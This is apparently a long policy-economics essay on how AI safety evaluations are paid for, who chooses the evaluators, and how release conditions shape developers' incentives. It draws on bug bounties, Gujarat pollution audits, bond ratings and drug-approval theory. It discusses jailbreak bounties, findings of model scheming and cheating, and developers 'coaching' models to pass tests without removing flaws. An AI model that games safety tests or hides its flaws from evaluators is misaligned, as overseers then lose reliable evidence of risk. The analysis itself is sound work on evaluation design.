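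Other assumptions fit less well. In the models, the supplier's effort affects the first signal, but the supplier cannot choose it. An evaluator writes its own report and can make careless work sound careful, so the first signal should be something the evaluator cannot easily shape, such as complete test logs or its success at finding planted flaws. The buyer in the models also wants to know the true quality. A developer may prefer not to know about a flaw, and would then choose not to inspect the report that most needs inspection. The right to order a second opinion is therefore more valuable when a relying party holds it.

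### Bug bounties

The closest existing practice to a bonus per flaw is the bug bounty, in which a company pays any outsider who reports a security flaw that the company can confirm. OpenAI opened one in 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. It covered ordinary security flaws but excluded harmful or false answers from the models, which are much of what safety evaluators look for. OpenAI excluded them because it did not regard them as separate bugs that it could fix directly.

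Anthropic included one such risk by defining a target that it could check. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes a protected model answer a whole list of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for one, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration of a later version. Within about a week, four people got through all eight of its levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The later version refused fewer harmless requests, so the second result does not show that the first group missed a flaw in the earlier version. But someone who read only the first result could easily have been too confident about the later version.

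A bounty can buy effort cheaply. If one person had won the top prize in the first programme, Anthropic would have paid about $5 for each hour of searching. Many participants presumably had other motives, such as practice, curiosity or reputation. A company cannot count on such motives for dull work, or for a search that takes a skilled team several months.

Competition for a single prize also weakens each participant's incentive to search thoroughly. Suppose ten people face the same search costs and probabilities as in the running example, and those who find the flaw draw lots for one bonus. If the other nine search thoroughly, a successful searcher wins only one time in eight, so the bonus must be 400 instead of 50 to make thorough work worthwhile. The developer gets many more chances to find the flaw, but it pays for much duplicated work.

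Bounty hunters usually have no more access than ordinary users, and they don't have to report failed searches. When nobody claims the prize, the public may not know whether hundreds of experts tried or none did. A contract can require an evaluator to record what it tried and for how long, even if it found nothing.

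## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

An evaluator usually has to report any serious flaw it finds to the company that chose it. It may also need that company's money, or its permission to do another evaluation next year. The reaction it expects from the company can affect how hard it looks for flaws and what it writes. The best evidence on this comes from pollution auditing and bond rating, and there is much less from AI.

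### What evaluators want besides accuracy

Future fees can matter more to a commercial evaluator than the fee it is earning now. CNBC (2026) reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. With more salaries to pay and investors to satisfy, it needs repeat customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" The owners may also hope to sell the company, and a developer is a likely buyer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of the evaluators it signed in November, and Goodfire turned it down.

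A nonprofit evaluator that charges nothing still needs access to unreleased models and internal records. Without it, its researchers can't do much of the work they joined to do, or publish the findings that build their reputations. The nonprofit also needs donors, who have their own views about AI. Many of its staff probably took the job because they think advanced AI is dangerous. That belief can make them search harder, but also make them more likely to read an ambiguous result as a bad sign.

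Reputation gives an evaluator conflicting incentives, because readers value one that is accurate and hard to fool, while developers value one that is discreet, quick and easy to work with.

These interests can bias an evaluation even if everything in the report is true. In the worked example (all sums in millions of dollars), a thorough search costs the evaluator 5 and finds an existing flaw with probability 0.8, while a cursory search is free and finds it with probability 0.3. An evaluator on a flat fee searches thoroughly only if finding a flaw is worth at least 50 to it. Suppose a finding is worth exactly 50 to the evaluator because of its sense of mission, but it expects to lose 10 through reduced access if it reports one. The finding is then worth only 40. Allowing for the chance that there is no flaw, a thorough search raises the probability of a finding by 0.1. The extra effort is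 therefore worth 4 but costs 5, so the evaluator switches to the cursory search. It still reports every flaw it finds, but the expected loss more than doubles for anyone who assumes the search was thorough.

### Bias towards alarm

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Anton Leicht worries about the opposite bias. He argues that the press and social media reward evaluators for finding that a model *can* do something frightening. A headline about a model that schemes in 1% of trials is almost as good as one about a model that schemes in half of them, so evaluators gain little from measuring how often the behaviour occurs.

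Developers can benefit from such findings too, because evidence of a dangerous ability also shows that a model is capable. Leicht thinks that evidence of scheming and planning supports OpenAI's claim to be on track to human-level AI. Developers can amplify the results they like by choosing which evaluators get access and which findings to feature when they release a model. On this account, a developer and an evaluator may both prefer an alarming report, as long as it doesn't delay the release.

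Leicht also points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for more evaluation, so opponents can say that the campaigners are lobbying for their sister organisations' income. Evaluators have some influence on policy. A commenter on *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a critical post on LessWrong, defends evaluators partly by arguing that their work helped to get AI regulations passed.

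In the worked example, a false alarm is less harmful than a false pass. Passing a flawed model adds 460 to society's loss compared with catching it, while failing a sound one adds 40 through needless delay. Even though sound models are four times as common as flawed ones, a one-point rise in the false-pass rate adds 0.92 to the expected loss, compared with 0.32 for the same rise in the false-alarm rate. If a thorough evaluator also failed half of all sound models, its failing verdict would still justify a delay, because the chance of a flaw would be 29%, well above the 8% needed.

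Leicht would reply that people don't reason this way. If companies release one model after another despite frightening reports and nothing terrible happens, the public will learn to ignore the reports, including one that warns of a real danger. He therefore wants evaluations to end in a definite recommendation, so that outsiders can later check who raised false alarms.

Leicht was writing when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, and he gives arguments and examples but no count of exaggerated findings. METR's conduct over GPT-5.4 fits his account poorly, because METR halved its striking first estimate of the model's time horizon after a review. But Leicht expects most of the bias to come from which topics evaluators choose to study, and one correction is little evidence about that.

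### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors' reports depend on who chooses and pays them comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and send the readings to the state regulator. Under the usual system, each factory chooses and pays its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They selected about half of the plants at random and changed the terms of their audits:

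- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements
- independent technical staff measured the pollution again at a random fifth of the plants, soon after the auditor's visit
- in the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched those repeat measurements.

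The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who reported that 7% of the plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. If every plant reported as over the limit really was, the auditors passed 52 of every 59 violators, a false-pass rate of 88%. In the worked example, a test becomes worthless at a false-pass rate of about 35%.

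Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' emissions vary), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This matters because more honest reports would not have reduced pollution in Gujarat if the factories and the regulator had ignored them.

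Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants with the new terms than at the plants that had hired them. A few dishonest firms that the reform happened to exclude therefore cannot explain all of the old system's false reports.

The experiment cannot show how much of this effect came from central payment, because Duflo and colleagues introduced it together with random assignment and re-checks, and then added a reward for accuracy. Perhaps re-checks alone would have achieved most of the effect, because an auditor who expects a second measurement has less reason to invent the first. The size of the fee may also have mattered. An auditor paid less than it costs to sample a chimney properly has a reason to make up the reading, however they were chosen. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't prove that developers shouldn't pay evaluators.

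The results are also hard to apply to AI. A second team can check a factory audit by measuring the same chimney and comparing the reading with a legal limit. Two teams of AI evaluators may disagree because they used different methods, and neither can look up the right answer. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do roughly the same job, and a regulator with the power to punish factories. Still, the experiment shows how bad reporting can become when the inspected party chooses and pays the auditor, even for something as easy to measure as soot.

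### When Standard & Poor's began to charge issuers

Bond ratings offer evidence on the effect of payment alone. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and S&P followed in 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

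*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain why the difference disappeared.

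S&P raised its ratings only where it had most to gain, on bonds that promised higher fees and on bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers would benefit most from a generous rating. If S&P had just adopted a better method when it changed its prices, ratings would probably have risen more evenly across bonds.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. But the study isolates the effect of changing who pays far better than the Gujarat experiment does, and the effect is in the direction that critics of developer-paid evaluation expect. The study also suggests looking for this bias in AI evaluations done for the largest clients and in evaluations of models that are close to failing.

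### Shopping for a good result

A developer can hire several honest evaluators and still get a misleading verdict if it publishes only the result it likes best. In finance this is called *ratings shopping*. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models agencies that each give an unbiased opinion. If an asset is simple, the opinions are similar and the issuer gains little by choosing among them. If it is complex, the opinions differ more, so the most favourable one, which the issuer publishes, overstates the asset's quality on average. Investors who don't allow for this selection pay too much. More agencies make the problem worse, because the issuer has more opinions to choose from.

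AI models are complex in this sense. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted cheating.

In the worked example, a model that passes one thorough search has a 4.8% chance of a flaw, which is low enough to justify release. Suppose the developer hires two thorough evaluators whose errors are independent. If it must publish both results and both are passes, the chance of a flaw falls to 1%. If it may publish either result and hide the other, a flawed model gets at least one pass 36% of the time, and the chance of a flaw after a published pass rises to 8.3%. The expected harm from release is then 41, slightly more than the cost of a delay. A published pass therefore no longer justifies release, and the evaluations are worthless to the relying party even though the evaluators did the same work.

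*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds agencies that are willing to understate risk. An agency in the model weighs the extra business it would win by doing so against the damage to its reputation if the bond fails. It inflates ratings more when many investors take them at face value, and when failures are rare, as in a boom. Competition can again do harm, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can buy another's.

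Concern for its reputation may do little to stop an evaluator from hiding flaws when failures take a long time to appear, as they may with AI models. If an evaluator's future work for a developer is worth 10 and its reputation is worth 50, it gains by hiding a flaw whenever the chance of exposure is below one in five.

As a remedy, Bolton and colleagues consider making issuers pay before they see the rating and publishing every rating automatically. An AI contract could copy this by requiring the developer to announce each evaluator when the work starts and to pay regardless of the outcome. Each evaluator would publish at least its overall verdict and disclose if the work ended early. This is stricter than current practice. METR let companies withdraw from its *Frontier Risk Report* without public notice, and developers decide which evaluations to mention when they release a model.

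### How little a single certifier may reveal

Even if competition encourages shopping, a single trusted evaluator may not be safer. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) considers a certifier that can find out a product's quality perfectly, never lies, and announces in advance both its fee and how much it will reveal. He finds that in many settings a monopoly certifier reveals only whether a product meets a minimum standard. In the simplest case, sellers pay the certifier even though it reveals nothing.

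This works because buyers assume the worst about a seller that avoids the certifier. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of model, which cause a customer an expected loss of 0, 25 or 50. Each developer knows which kind it has and cannot repair it. Customers pay for an uncertified model as if its expected loss were 50. If the certifier publishes exactly what it finds, it can charge 50 and attract only the developers with the best third of models, or charge 25 and attract those with the best two thirds. Either way, it earns an average of 16.7 across all developers. If it gives every applicant the same certificate, customers treat a certified model as average, with an expected loss of 25. The certificate is then worth 25 to every developer, including those with the worst models, so the certifier can charge them all 25.

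When some products do more harm than good, a certifier earns more by rejecting those and giving all the others the same pass. So even an honest certifier that knows much more about a product can profit most by reporting only that it meets the standard.

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. This result differs from Skreta and Veldkamp's because Lizzeri assumes that buyers understand what each certificate means and become suspicious when one is missing, whereas Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors take the best rating at face value. Whether more evaluators would help the public therefore depends on whether relying parties know which evaluators a developer has hired. They could learn this from a public register of contracts.

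Nonprofit evaluators don't try to maximise income, so Lizzeri's result applies to them only loosely. METR, for example, publishes far more than a pass or fail when its contracts permit. The incentive Lizzeri describes would be stronger for a commercial firm that became the only evaluator whose name insurers and large customers recognised.

### Who chooses and pays in AI

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* gives the best overview of the market. It covers 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities, risks and tests, and matches each evaluation they cite to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of 519 evaluations, developers ran 68% themselves. A small number of outside organisations ran the rest, and the same ones appear in different developers' cards. Some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The funding comes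 from a few charitable, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. The survey can include only what evaluators and funders disclose, so evaluators could be more financially dependent than it shows.

METR relies on donations and takes no payment for assessing risk. However, it says the access and tokens it gets from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and other companies also support its research and engineering. A dispute with one of these companies could therefore disrupt that work as well as an evaluation.

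On 14 August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months. Its contributions for the whole of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. With this much money, METR could lose any one developer's goodwill and still pay its staff of fewer than 50. But it could not buy the access it would lose, because it needs the developer's consent to evaluate the most capable closed models. METR's list of model evaluations marks only three as having had no company involvement, and all three were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba whose weights anyone could download.

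Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, which it chose in September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic justified the direct payment by "the importance and urgency of this work". It said that no settled system for funding independent evaluation existed and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Those sums cover more than evaluation, but at an average of at least $200 million a year each, they are far larger than any nonprofit evaluator's budget. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models and may have a stronger interest in that business than in the evaluation fee.

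In all of these cases the developer chooses the evaluator. Anthropic picked Accenture and decides which evaluators advance to its higher tiers. OpenAI picked its four assessors and in many cases also approves the individual members of their teams, as Mother Jones reports. This power lets a company reject someone for a sound security reason, but it also lets the company turn away a researcher who was difficult last time. No outside body assigns evaluators to developers in the way that the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to plants.

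### METR on its own judgement

METR has described the effect of this dependence on its work more openly than any other evaluator. In a footnote to the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It said this affected the design of the exercise, including the option to leave silently, and smaller decisions along the way.

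The footnote gives examples. METR had "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. The companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention every removal because it judged that the removals mattered little to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies.

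METR stands by its conclusions, and some of these decisions would be reasonable even for an evaluator with no ties to developers, since any careful author leaves out claims that are hard to defend. The public loses more from the missing comparisons between developers. Customers, insurers and regulators often have to decide which of several developers is the most careful, and in early 2026 METR was one of very few outsiders with evidence from four of them.

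No developer paid METR for this report, and none had the right to block it. Developers still had influence because METR relied on them for access and wanted to be invited back. A ban on payment would therefore leave much of an evaluator's dependence on developers in place.

METR's November criticism of Anthropic's public risk report is evidence on the other side. METR needs Anthropic for further work, and it published the criticism shortly before what could be the largest share offering ever, as KSL notes. Dependence clearly doesn't stop METR from speaking up about a central conclusion. Judging by METR's own footnote, it affects tone, emphasis and secondary findings, where outsiders would find the effect hard to detect.

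### The evaluators' open letter

In a public letter of September 2026, evaluators tried to set common conditions. Its signers include Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural network research. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* lists three demands: independent control of findings, broad access to AI labs, and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide describes an open letter from evaluators, apparently the same one, with a further demand that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

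Acting together makes sense for organisations with so little bargaining power. A developer can replace one evaluator that insists on publishing freely, but if all the competent ones insist, it has to accept the condition or go without a credible evaluation. The letter isn't binding, though, so an evaluator that needs the work may still accept weaker terms.

Protection from retaliation most directly affects the evaluator's effort. In the example at the start of this section, the evaluator stopped searching thoroughly because it expected to lose access worth 10 if it found something. A contract could remove that fear by guaranteeing access to the developer's next two models whatever the evaluator finds, and by letting the developer end the agreement early only for a stated cause, such as a security breach. A developer acting in good faith would give up very little by accepting these terms.

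Even if all these demands were met, developers could still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator with full control of its findings could lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor.

### Four sources of money

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four ways to produce the tests: a government can build them, hire contractors, or give grants to outside organisations, or the AI companies can build them. They propose nine criteria for choosing among these, and stress that the choice involves skill and information as well as conflicts of interest. The people who know most about a model usually work for its developer. Choosing who pays for evaluations involves a similar trade-off, because each source of money makes the evaluator less dependent on one party but more dependent on another.

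| Who pays | Dependence it removes | Dependence it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | On donors and public budgets | On the developer for fees and repeat work |
| Donors | On the developer's fees | On a few donors and their views |
| A pooled levy on developers | On any single developer's fees | On whoever runs the pool and, if it is voluntary, on its largest members |
| Government | On developers and donors for income | On yearly budgets and the politicians who set them |

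Payment by the developer is quick to arrange, can grow with the industry, and puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. It has the weakness that Jiang, Stanford and Xie found in bond ratings, and small evaluators are the most exposed to it. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present funding of assessors brittle and unsustainable because many are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess.

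Donations remove the fee, but donors can withdraw their money as easily as customers can. An evaluator with two or three large donors may avoid topics that don't interest those donors and favour findings that confirm their fears. A donor who owns shares in a developer would bring back the original conflict of interest in a less visible form. Donors also have little reason to pay for routine checks of many similar models, which a working system would need.

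In a pooled levy, developers pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, much as Gujarat's central pool did. In the worked example, a thorough search costs 5 and a re-check of every clean report adds 4.2 on average, so a fund covering ten models a year needs 92. If each developer contributes according to its revenue, its bill stays the same whether its evaluator is strict or lenient. But if membership is voluntary and one company supplies half of the money, it can put half of the evaluators' jobs at risk by threatening to leave. The levy must therefore be compulsory, or commit its members for several years. If the industry appoints the person who runs the fund, evaluators will still have a reason to please the industry as a whole.

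A government-funded evaluator doesn't need to please companies or donors for income, and a government can keep a specialist team together between model releases. But the team then depends on politicians' annual funding decisions. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to prioritise money for CAISI's parent agency (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). A government may also want its AI industry to grow, or want to buy the model being tested for its own use. Where testing depends on voluntary agreements, as it does for CAISI, the government evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to get access, just as METR does.

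Leicht proposes separating the party that orders an evaluation from the one that performs it. Government institutes or civil society groups would hire commercial evaluators who are less attached to a cause. This would reduce the influence of both the developer and the evaluator's own mission. But the evaluators would then depend on a new customer, who may want alarming or reassuring results.

### Choosing matters as much as paying

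All four arrangements leave open who picks the evaluator for a particular job. If a pool pays but each developer picks its own evaluator from an approved list, an evaluator that reports a flaw may still lose the next job. If the developer instead pays a fee fixed in advance to an evaluator that someone else assigned, a harsh report doesn't reduce the evaluator's chance of future work. On this reasoning, having someone else choose the evaluator would do more to protect honest reporting than having someone else pay, though no experiment has yet separated the two effects.

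Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat. SecureBio can't replace Goodfire, because testing a model's knowledge of pathogens and interpreting its internal workings need different skills. An administrator would have to draw lots within each speciality, and some specialities may have only two or three competent groups. The chosen group would need security clearance from the developer before it started. Developers would also get evaluators who didn't know their systems, which is why Anthropic started new evaluators in its lowest tier. Assigning each evaluator for two or three years would give it time to learn the developer's systems.

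Developers would probably ask for a right to reject an assigned evaluator. Even a small right to do so can undo much of the benefit of assignment. Suppose evaluators are drawn at random from four qualified candidates, and the developer may strike one before each draw. If it strikes the strictest, that evaluator's chance of getting the job falls from one in four to zero, so each evaluator has a reason not to be the strictest. A safer rule would let the developer object only on stated grounds, such as a poor security record or work for a rival, and leave the decision to the administrator.

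## Does making release or a licence depend on the result align incentives?

If the developer may release the model whatever the evaluator reports, the evaluator changes nothing, even if no developer can punish it. Under *conditional release*, the developer may release, license or sell the system only if it passes. The condition can come from the developer's own promise, a customer's contract or a regulator, and the source determines who can waive it.

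### Who sets the condition

Developers' promises mostly take the form of *if-then commitments*, which a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer explains. The developer names a capability and the safeguards it would require, and promises to delay release or further development until those safeguards are ready. In the primer's main example, the capability is advising a malicious user well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI's framework at the time rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk. With safeguards in place, a model had to be rated medium or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and high or below for OpenAI to continue developing it.

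The developer usually runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the promise, so the promise binds it only to the extent that it would lose trust by breaking it. In the worked example (all sums in millions of dollars), repairing a flawed model costs 40, so a developer will keep a promise to repair before release if the trust it would otherwise lose is worth more than 40. But if release is worth 1,000 and a rival would take a third of that during the delay, keeping the promise costs more than 370, and the same concern for trust may not be enough.

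A customer can write an acceptance test into a purchase or licence contract and refuse to pay if the model fails. The developer cannot waive this test, but the customer sets it to protect itself. Society should reject a model once the chance of a flaw exceeds 8%. A customer that would bear 50 of the harm and lose 15 by waiting should reject the model only if that chance exceeds 30%. This customer would accept an untested model with a 20% chance of a flaw, which society should reject. If a stricter customer refuses the model, the developer can sell it to someone else.

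The customer also needs the developer to keep supplying the model that passed. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, study a provider that can secretly send a customer's requests to a cheaper model. They show that two common ways of paying for quality fail when the customer can leave at any time:

- If the customer pays for each success and leaves after the first one, the provider receives a single payment whichever model it uses. In their data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost about 3.4 times as much, so the provider would earn more with the older model.
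- If the customer pays only for an unbroken run of successes and leaves after the first failure, the provider receives nothing and has no reason to use the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues instead base payment on how much better the whole record of results fits the good model than the cheap one. The provider then prefers the good model whatever rule the customer uses to decide when to leave. This works for quality because each task gives the customer some evidence of it, but a rare, catastrophic flaw may not show up in the record until it causes harm.

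When a regulator must permit release, the requirement covers every customer, and the developer cannot waive it. Most of the theory of conditional release is about this kind of requirement, and its usual example is the approval of new drugs.

### Screening out developers that know about a flaw

An approval test affects which products companies submit as well as which ones pass. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, models a company that knows whether its product is good and a regulator that does not. The regulator announces how strong the evidence must be, and the company decides whether to pay for a trial. It does so only if its chance of approval, multiplied by the value of approval, is at least the cost of the trial. To deter every company that knows its product is bad, the regulator must keep the false-pass rate *f* below the ratio of the trial's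 cost *c* to the value of release *R*. With a test that costs 5 and a release worth 1,000,

$$f < \frac{c}{R} = \frac{5}{1000} = 0.005$$

At a false-pass rate of 0.05, a developer that knows its model is flawed gains 0.05 × 1,000 − 5 = 45 on average from one attempt. If it may try up to four times and the results are independent, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 0.19. If it stops at the first pass, its average gain is about 167.

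The regulator can apply this rule without knowing how many bad products exist. This is useful because, as Tetenov notes, anyone can invent thousands of worthless ideas, and a test that sometimes passes them will attract more. He proves that the rule gives the regulator the best possible outcome against the worst mix of applicants. In the later version of the paper, *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), he puts the limit at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large and expensive trial that usually precedes a drug's approval.

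When a product is very profitable, a test must pass a much smaller share of ineffective versions to deter their makers from applying. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that costs a drug's maker $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million and does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the maker expects to gain $40 million. If there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and all their makers applied, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

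Bates and colleagues also calculate what a company would earn on average by submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They assume the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Requirement | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
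| Success in one trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | about 0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The FDA has more discretion than these rules allow for, and a company must usually get through earlier trials first. In a calculation in The Cancer Letter, 360 of 400 ineffective drugs fail in Phase II at a cost of $1.8 billion. The other 40 enter Phase III at a cost of $880 million, and one reaches the market. That drug would have to earn well over $2.5 billion to justify the attempt. Requiring products to pass early stages therefore deters bluffing even if the final test is imperfect.

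AI evaluation is closer to the right-hand side of the table. SecureBio had four days to test GPT-6 Astra, and a few days of testing cost little compared with the revenue from a leading model. In the worked example, a thorough search has a false-pass rate of 0.2, so a developer that knows its model is flawed gains 195 on average by applying. Society could rely on that search when one model in five was flawed. But if the prospect of a licence attracts so many flawed models that they make up over 30% of submissions, the chance of a flaw after a pass exceeds 8% and the pass no longer justifies release.

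A regulator could restore the deterrent by requiring a model to pass two tests. If each test wrongly passes 5% of flawed models and their errors are independent, a flawed model passes both one time in 400. A developer that must pay for both tests then expects to lose 7.5.

An application fee would also deter bluffing. With a single test at a false-pass rate of 0.05, a fee above 45 makes bluffing unprofitable, while a developer whose sound model passes 95% of the time still gains about 900. This is a reason to make developers pay for evaluations even where someone else chooses the evaluator. But the fee also excludes small developers that cannot raise the money.

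Screening of this kind deters only developers that are almost certain of a flaw. Suppose the false-pass rate is 0.004, which is below the limit, and a sound model always passes. A developer that thinks its model is 99% likely to be flawed still gains about 9 by applying, because the 1% chance that the model is sound is worth 10 to it. If the model passes, there is still a 28% chance that it is flawed. Tetenov's 2014 draft shows that his rule still protects the regulator when companies are uncertain and trial results follow a normal distribution, but this example shows that the rule does not protect the regulator in every case.

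Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, also study companies with uncertain beliefs about their products. In their model, changing the approval threshold affects both who applies and who passes. They find a critical threshold above and below which the regulator's errors change in a predictable direction, which makes the best threshold easier to find. They tested the model against public data on drug approvals, but no comparable record of approvals exists for AI models.

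### Licences that grow with the evidence

In the contracts that Bates and colleagues analyse, the company pays for a trial and receives a licence to earn up to an amount that depends on the strength of the evidence. They call a contract *incentive-aligned* if a company with a bad product can't expect to earn more from the licence than the trial costs. Only these contracts give a regulator the best worst-case result across possible mixes of applicants. In such a contract, the cap on earnings divided by the cost of the trial must be an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is bad.

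In the worked example, a developer that passes one test with a false-pass rate of 0.05 could receive a licence to earn up to 100, because 0.05 × 100 equals the test's cost of 5. To earn the full 1,000, it would have to take a second, independent test and give up the first licence if it failed. A developer that knows its model is flawed would keep the 100, because it expects only 45 from taking the second test. A developer whose sound model passes 95% of the time would take the second test, because it expects 945 from doing so. The scheme works only if failing the second test means losing the first licence. Otherwise, a developer with a flawed model would take the second test as well, and applying would become profitable for it.

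Evaluators often change their tests as results arrive. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to such cases. In its model, a regulator decides how widely a company may market its product.

Limiting sales works better for drugs than for AI. A drug's harm grows roughly with the number of patients who take it, so capping sales limits the damage. With AI, one customer who uses a model to build a weapon could cause most of the harm, even if the developer's revenue is small. An AI licence might therefore have to restrict who can use the model and for what, as well as how much the developer earns.

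### Repair or coaching

The best argument for conditional release is that it can make a developer repair a flaw that would harm others. Without a condition, a developer that bears less than 8% of the harm releases the flawed model. Suppose instead that the model must pass a test before release, that release is worth 1,000 to the developer, and that a repaired model passes 95% of the time. After paying 40 for the repair and 5 for the test, the developer expects to earn 905, compared with 45 if it submits the model unrepaired.

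The developer can also *coach* the model, meaning train it to do well on the test without removing the flaw. In the example, coaching costs 10, or 15 including the test. Coaching is therefore more profitable than repair if 1,000 times the coached model's pass rate, less 15, exceeds 905, which requires a pass rate above 0.92.

| What the developer does with a flawed model | Total cost, including the test | Chance of a pass | Expected profit |
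|---|---|---|---|
| Submits it unchanged | 5 | 0.05 | 45 |
| Coaches it with moderate success | 15 | 0.60 | 585 |
| Coaches it very successfully | 15 | 0.95 | 935 |
| Repairs it | 45 | 0.95 | 905 |
| Repairs and coaches it | 55 | 0.97 | 915 |

A developer that has repaired its model may still coach it, as the last row shows. At these stakes, coaching pays for itself if it raises the chance of a pass by more than one percentage point. If most developers coach their models, whether or not the models are sound, a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety. A developer can also coach its model unintentionally. If it adjusts the model until it passes an internal copy of the test, it may only have taught the model to behave well in that setting.

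The more release is worth, the higher the pass rate coaching must produce to beat repair. If release were worth 100, a pass rate of 0.65 would be enough. If it were worth 10,000, coaching would need a pass rate of almost 0.95, because the 30 it saves would matter less. A valuable licence therefore encourages real repair when the test is hard to fool, and coaching when it is easy to fool.

Liability can make repairing a model more profitable than coaching it to pass. If the developer bears 8% of any harm, a coached model must pass almost 96% of the time to be more profitable than a repaired one. Above 16%, coaching is less profitable even if it guarantees a pass. The same liability barely changes the false-pass rate needed for screening. A developer that bears 16% of the harm still values a flawed release at 920, so the false-pass rate must stay below 0.0054 to deter it, compared with 0.005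 without liability. Liability and a release condition address different problems, so they work better together.

Evaluators can make coaching harder by keeping their tests secret and writing new ones for each model. They can also look for signs of coaching if they have the right access. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo includes access to relevant training data, which Apollo could use to check whether the company trained a model on material that closely resembles a test.

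### Who decides when testing stops

The company in Tetenov's model already knows whether its product is good and tests only to persuade the regulator. AI developers also test to learn whether their product is good, and a release condition affects how long they keep testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies a company that pays for research whose results everyone can see. The company profits from approval whether or not the product is good, while the regulator gains only if it is good. At any moment the company can continue testing, give up or ask for approval. The paper compares three ways of dividing the power to end the research.

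If the developer can make one final request, it stops testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough to persuade the regulator. In the worked example, that happens when the chance of a flaw falls to 8%. If testing cost nothing, the developer could obtain approval for every sound model and about 35% of flawed ones. A test with that false-pass rate is worthless to society, as earlier sections showed. The regulator understands the evidence perfectly but gains nothing from it, because the developer stops testing before the evidence becomes any more useful.

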